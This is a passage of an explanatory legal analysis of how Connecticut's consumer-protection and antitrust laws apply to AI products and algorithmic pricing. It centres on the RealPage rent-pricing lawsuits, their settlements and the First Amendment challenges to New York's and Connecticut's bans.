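Unlike the CTDPA, CUTPA lets individuals sue if an unfair or deceptive business practice causes them to lose money or property. Tong applies CUTPA to misleading claims about AI and the Connecticut Antitrust Act to competitors that use AI to coordinate prices. The lawsuits over rent-pricing software, in which Connecticut is a plaintiff, are the fullest test so far of whether old laws of this kind work against algorithmic pricing.

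### What counts as deceptive or unfair

CUTPA doesn't define "unfair" or "deceptive", so courts have supplied the tests. The Connecticut Supreme Court adopted the FTC's test for deception. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The state doesn't have to prove that the business meant to mislead or knew its claim was false. This matters for AI because a vendor may sincerely believe an accuracy figure that it never checked.

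The test for unfairness is looser. Judges ask whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injures consumers or other businesses. A practice can be unfair because it strongly meets one of these criteria or because it meets all three to a lesser degree. In 1994, Congress narrowed the federal test to focus on injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Connecticut's courts have kept the older rule, which gives Tong broader authority over unfair practices than the FTC has.

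### Investigations, private suits and penalties

The attorney general can demand records, compel testimony and enter business premises to investigate a possible violation, as Privacy World notes. Unlike under section 3-129g, he doesn't need to show a pattern of conduct, so one misleading advertisement can be enough.

Private plaintiffs have to show a measurable loss, but courts interpret this requirement loosely. In *Hinchliffe v. American Motors* (1981), car buyers alleged that the manufacturer had falsely advertised full-time four-wheel drive. The Connecticut Supreme Court held that buyers suffer a loss if they get something different from what they paid for, even if they can't put an exact figure on it. By the same reasoning, a landlord that paid for bias-tested screening software and received an untested product could sue the vendor. A rejected tenant would have more trouble because she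 didn't buy the software, though any screening fee she paid might count as a loss. A plaintiff who wins can recover actual losses, and the judge may add punitive damages and attorneys' fees.

Civil penalties go to the state. Only the attorney general can ask for them, and only if the business knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful. The maximum is $5,000 per violation, or $25,000 for violating a court order under the act. CUTPA doesn't specify what counts as one violation. If a vendor sends 40 landlords a brochure with a false claim, 25 of them buy the software, and it scores 6,000 applicants, it is unclear whether to count violations by brochure, sale or applicant.

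| What the judge counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The brochure | 1 | $5,000 |
| Landlords who bought the software | 25 | $125,000 |
| Landlords who received the brochure | 40 | $200,000 |
| Applicants whom the software scored | 6,000 | $30 million |

The federal case *United States v. Reader's Digest* (1981) offers some guidance. The appeals court counted almost 18 million pieces of mail as separate violations of an FTC order but upheld a penalty of only $1.75 million, about ten cents each. On that approach, counting each copy of the brochure seems reasonable. Counting applicants would be hard to justify, since none of them saw the false claim. The judge also has discretion to award much less than the maximum, or nothing, as the trial court did in the Indie Guns case that Tong is appealing.

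### Three of the memorandum's examples

Orrick reports that one of Tong's examples is the use of AI to misrepresent a product's qualities or certifications. False claims about an AI product itself meet the same test. The FTC brought such a case in December 2024 against IntelliVision, which advertised its facial recognition software as having no racial or gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised. Under CUTPA, a claim like IntelliVision's would probably be deceptive, because buyers would take it literally and it would affect their choice. A vendor that only called its software "smart" or "powerful" would be fairly safe, since no reasonable buyer takes those words as factual claims.

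Fabricated reviews are an easier case. If a restaurant has a chatbot write 200 reviews from invented customers, readers will believe they describe real experiences and may choose the restaurant because of them.

The company that makes the writing tool has a better defense. In 2024 the FTC accused one such company, Rytr, of giving its subscribers the means to produce false reviews, and Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the service. The FTC set that order aside in December 2025 as part of the Trump administration's AI policy. A vendor facing a similar claim in Connecticut could cite the reversal, though a state judge wouldn't have to follow it.

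Emergency pricing is the hardest of the three. Suppose a hardware store's software predicts a rush after a hurricane and raises the price of a generator from $900 to $1,900. If the price tag is accurate, the store has deceived nobody, so Tong would have to argue that the price was unfair. He could argue that it injured buyers, because people without power can't spend a week comparing prices. To argue that it also violated public policy, he could cite the state's separate law on price gouging, which Hartford Business Journal's *New CT laws on price gouging, junk fees, auto renewals* covers. The store might answer that its costs had risen, or that higher prices discourage hoarding and bring in more supplies.

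The use of software adds little to that argument, but it could affect the penalty. A store that knew its software raised prices with demand, and set no limit for emergencies, should have foreseen that prices would rise in an emergency. If it sold 300 generators at the higher price, the maximum penalty would be $1.5 million.

A court doesn't need to do this analysis if legislators have declared a particular practice unfair or deceptive. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *Public Act Summary* (2025) reports that they did so in 2025 for businesses that fail to disclose a total price, except in transactions covered by CUIPA. They did so again in 2026 for the CART Act's notice rules.

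### When pricing software breaks antitrust law

The Connecticut Antitrust Act bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, in much the same words as the federal Sherman Act, and Connecticut judges follow federal decisions when interpreting it. A landlord doesn't violate antitrust law just by charging a high rent. According to Privacy World, the antitrust examples in Tong's memorandum all involve coordination with competitors, and they cover both selling AI products and using AI to sell anything else.

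To see why coordination matters, suppose two landlords each own 100 similar apartments in the same part of Hartford, and most renters there choose between them.

| Monthly rent | Landlord A | Landlord B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2,000 | Rents 95, takes in $190,000 | Rents 95, takes in $190,000 |
| A charges $2,200, B charges $2,000 | Rents 80, takes in $176,000 | Rents 100, takes in $200,000 |
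| Both charge $2,200 | Rents 90, takes in $198,000 | Rents 90, takes in $198,000 |

If A raises its rent alone, it loses $14,000 a month because tenants go to B. If both raise their rents, each gains $8,000 a month. But then either one could gain another $2,000 by going back to the old rent while the other stayed high. This incentive to undercut protects tenants. When both keep the higher rent, 180 households pay $200 a month more and ten more apartments are empty.

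Now suppose both landlords buy the same pricing software, which uses only a landlord's own records and the rents that competitors advertise online. If both end up charging $2,200, they haven't broken antitrust law, because a business may match a competitor's public prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court similarly held that several Las Vegas hotels' licenses for the same pricing software did not restrain trade. The software didn't pool the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels could reject its recommendations.

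The answer may change if both landlords give the vendor their signed rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies, and the software uses B's data to advise A. Each landlord can then raise its rent with less fear that the other will undercut it, because the software would soon detect a cut. Courts judge an exchange of information under the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. The Second Circuit applied that rule in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), when it allowed a suit against oil companies that had shared data on salaries. A plaintiff has a better case if the data are recent, detailed and hidden from the public.

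The landlords face the greatest legal risk if they agree to follow the software's prices. That is price fixing, which is automatically illegal, even if the rents were reasonable. A court can find an agreement even if the landlords never met or spoke to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and demanded higher ticket prices. The distributors went along, and the US Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them because each had known that the others were getting the same proposal. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the common business partner as the hub.

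Antitrust law has a gap on algorithmic pricing that better evidence can't close. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that cut its price. If two landlords' programs did this in Hartford, tenants would pay more, but there might be no agreement to prosecute.

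### The suits against RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, in Nashville, took over the cases and let the main one proceed in December 2023. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion*, the judge relied heavily on the allegation that each landlord handed over confidential data knowing that its competitors were doing the same. But he applied the rule of reason rather than the automatic ban on price fixing, so the renters would have to prove harm to competition.

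Connecticut Public (2024) reported in March 2024 that Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wanted a new federal law to address pricing software because he believed existing antitrust law covered only companies that communicated directly. The Nashville ruling had already read the law more broadly. Blumenthal also named Greystar, which managed apartments in New Haven, Newington and Storrs, as a known user of price-fixing software.

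In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states, including Connecticut, sued RealPage in federal court in North Carolina. According to *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (Nguyen, 2026), the plaintiffs alleged that landlords had to hand over private information to use the software, including actual rents, discounts and which apartments would soon be available. RealPage allegedly pooled this information to recommend rents and pushed property managers to accept the recommendations automatically. The complaint quoted a landlord who called the use of other subscribers' data "classic price fixing". RealPage has denied wrongdoing and says that landlords are free to reject its recommendations.

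In January 2025 the governments added large landlords to the case: Greystar, Blackstone's LivCor, Camden, Cushman & Wakefield and its Pinnacle business, Willow Bridge, and Cortland. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Response in Opposition to Defendant RealPage's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) shows that nine states were plaintiffs by the next month. Connecticut has been in the case from the start as part of a coalition, which spreads the cost of the experts and data such a case needs.

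### The settlements

Cortland settled with the Justice Department when the government added the landlords to the suit. Greystar settled with the department later, and in 2025 it agreed to pay the states $7 million and not to use RealPage to set rents, according to WSOC-TV (2026). In June 2026 LivCor agreed to pay the nine states another $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. LivCor also agreed to stop using other landlords' nonpublic data to set its rents.

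The Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends rents, and to train its models on nonpublic data only if that data is at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid the government no money and, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap, did not admit wrongdoing.

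In the example of the two Hartford landlords, year-old data would still help the software learn how renters respond to prices, but it wouldn't reveal that B had cut its rent last week. The settlement therefore deals with the main danger while letting RealPage stay in business. But it binds only RealPage, and a competing vendor could argue that its product is different.

The renters' class actions ended with much more money, in settlements worth nearly $360 million that the Nashville court approved on October 15, 2026, Strupp reports. In July the court had ruled that five attorneys general with separate cases could seek fines and court orders but not damages on behalf of residents, because the settlements had already resolved those claims (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). Connecticut was not one of the five, but RealPage could make the same argument against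 it.

### The ruling in the states' case

After settling with the Justice Department, RealPage argued that the deal had made the states' claims moot, leaving nothing useful for the court to order. In September 2026 the states urged the judge to reject this argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. On October 2, Illinois and Oregon announced that the judge had refused to dismiss the case. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) lists Connecticut among the plaintiffs and says they want a court order against sharing nonpublic information and working together to inflate rents.

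The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, as in the early ruling against SafeRent, so the ruling does not decide whether RealPage broke the law. The states still have to prove that landlords pooled their data and followed the recommendations, and that rents rose as a result. Neither state's announcement explains the judge's reasoning, so readers can't tell from them whether the case survived mainly because of the alleged agreement on prices or the alleged sharing of data.

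Courts in other cases have mostly agreed that the theory is sound. Vickers (2026) reports in *Kentucky AG beats RealPage, landlords' motion to dismiss US antitrust claims* that Kentucky's claim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy survived a similar motion in February 2026. In May a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed some state claims but let the antitrust case proceed against RealPage and most of the landlords. Koenig (2026) reports in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* that the case proceeded because New Jersey had accused all but one of the landlords of largely handing their pricing decisions to RealPage. A landlord that regularly overrules its software would be in a safer position.

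No court is known to have found after a trial that RealPage violated antitrust law. The District of Columbia was due to try its case before a jury in March 2027, but the judge has canceled that date (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

### New York's ban and the First Amendment

In October 2025 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that forbids landlords to set rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". Broadly, that means collecting data from two or more landlords, analyzing it and recommending rents. The law also covers companies that operate or license such software, as Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* explains. The state doesn't have to prove that landlords agreed with one another.

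RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, the next month. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support* (2025) calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute" and argues that it violates the First Amendment because a recommendation is speech. According to Multifamily Dive, James defended the law by arguing that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much more than a competitive market would allow.

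On September 29, 2026, in the same week as the states' victory in North Carolina, Judge Valerie Caproni blocked the ban on landlords' use of the recommendations while the case continues. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them. A law that restricts commercial speech must pass "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a substantial government interest and a restriction that reasonably fits it. Caproni thought New York would probably fail this test but called her decision a "close call". Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

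New York's main difficulty is showing that its ban fits its purpose. The state has a substantial interest in preventing landlords from colluding, but its ban can also apply to software that uses only public information, which antitrust law normally allows. Covering so much innocent advice makes the ban harder to defend as a way of stopping collusion. James could reply that regulators can't easily tell what data an algorithm used, so a narrower rule would be easy to evade.

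New York asked Caproni to reconsider, and in late October RealPage urged her to stand by her ruling, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. She is not known to have ruled on the request by early December.

### Whether Connecticut's own ban is exposed

Since January 1, 2026, Connecticut's House Bill 8002 has also banned anyone from using "a revenue management device" to set rents or occupancy levels for homes, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026). Connecticut was the third state to restrict algorithmic pricing by statute, after New York and California. The main provision of California's law applies in any industry, but the law is the most cautious of the three because that provision requires a conspiracy or other illegal agreement.

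Like the provision that Caproni blocked, Connecticut's ban applies to setting rents with software, so a vendor could bring the same First Amendment claim. The ban's chances of surviving that claim would depend mostly on how broadly a court reads "revenue management device". If the term included software that uses only public listings, Connecticut's ban would have the same problem as New York's. An earlier bill in the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) targeted software that uses "nonpublic competitor data". A ban with that limit would be much easier to defend because it would restrict little that antitrust law clearly permits.

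Caproni's ruling doesn't bind any judge in Connecticut, and nobody is known to have challenged the Connecticut ban. But an appeal from her ruling would go to the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in Connecticut. In July 2026 the Second Circuit refused to block a New York City law on rental agents that landlords and brokers had challenged as unconstitutional. In August it held that the city violated the First Amendment by requiring delivery apps to share customer data with restaurants (Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says*). The August decision should worry Connecticut more, because it shows the court will protect a company's control over commercial data as speech.

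A law that requires disclosure is legally safer than a ban. In October 2025, another judge on Caproni's court dismissed a First Amendment challenge to a New York law that requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price (Clark Hill, *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*). The notice requirement in Connecticut's Senate Bill 4, which covers prices raised using personal data, resembles that law.

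### Old laws and new ones against the same software

In one week, one court let an antitrust case against RealPage go forward and another blocked a law written for products like RealPage's. The two rulings support Tong's reliance on existing law to some extent. Antitrust law targets agreements that harm competition, and the US Supreme Court settled in *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949) that businesses can't excuse an illegal agreement by saying they made it with words. New York's law instead prohibits acting on a recommendation, whether or not anyone has colluded, which is why RealPage could present it as a restriction on speech.

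But the two rulings differ less than they appear to, because both came early in a case. The North Carolina judge decided only that the states' allegations were good enough to pursue, while Caproni thought the New York case was close and could still change her mind. RealPage could still win in North Carolina and lose in New York.

The old law is also slow. Four years after the first renters sued, no jury has decided whether the software was illegal. Renters and governments have obtained large payments and changes to RealPage's product, but only through settlements, so other vendors can still dispute what the law allows. New York's ban would have applied to every vendor and landlord at once, without requiring expert evidence about what rents would have been in a competitive market.

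Connecticut's legislators evidently didn't think the Antitrust Act was enough on its own, because they passed a ban that took effect eight weeks before Tong issued his memorandum. The best argument for such a ban is that it can prohibit the exchange of confidential data without requiring the state to prove an agreement or measure its effect on rents. RealPage accepted similar limits in its federal settlement, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that they are unworkable. If a court blocked Connecticut's ban, Tong could still sue under antitrust law. He would have no clear way to challenge software that raises rents without an agreement or shared data, though he could try to argue that its use is unfair under CUTPA.
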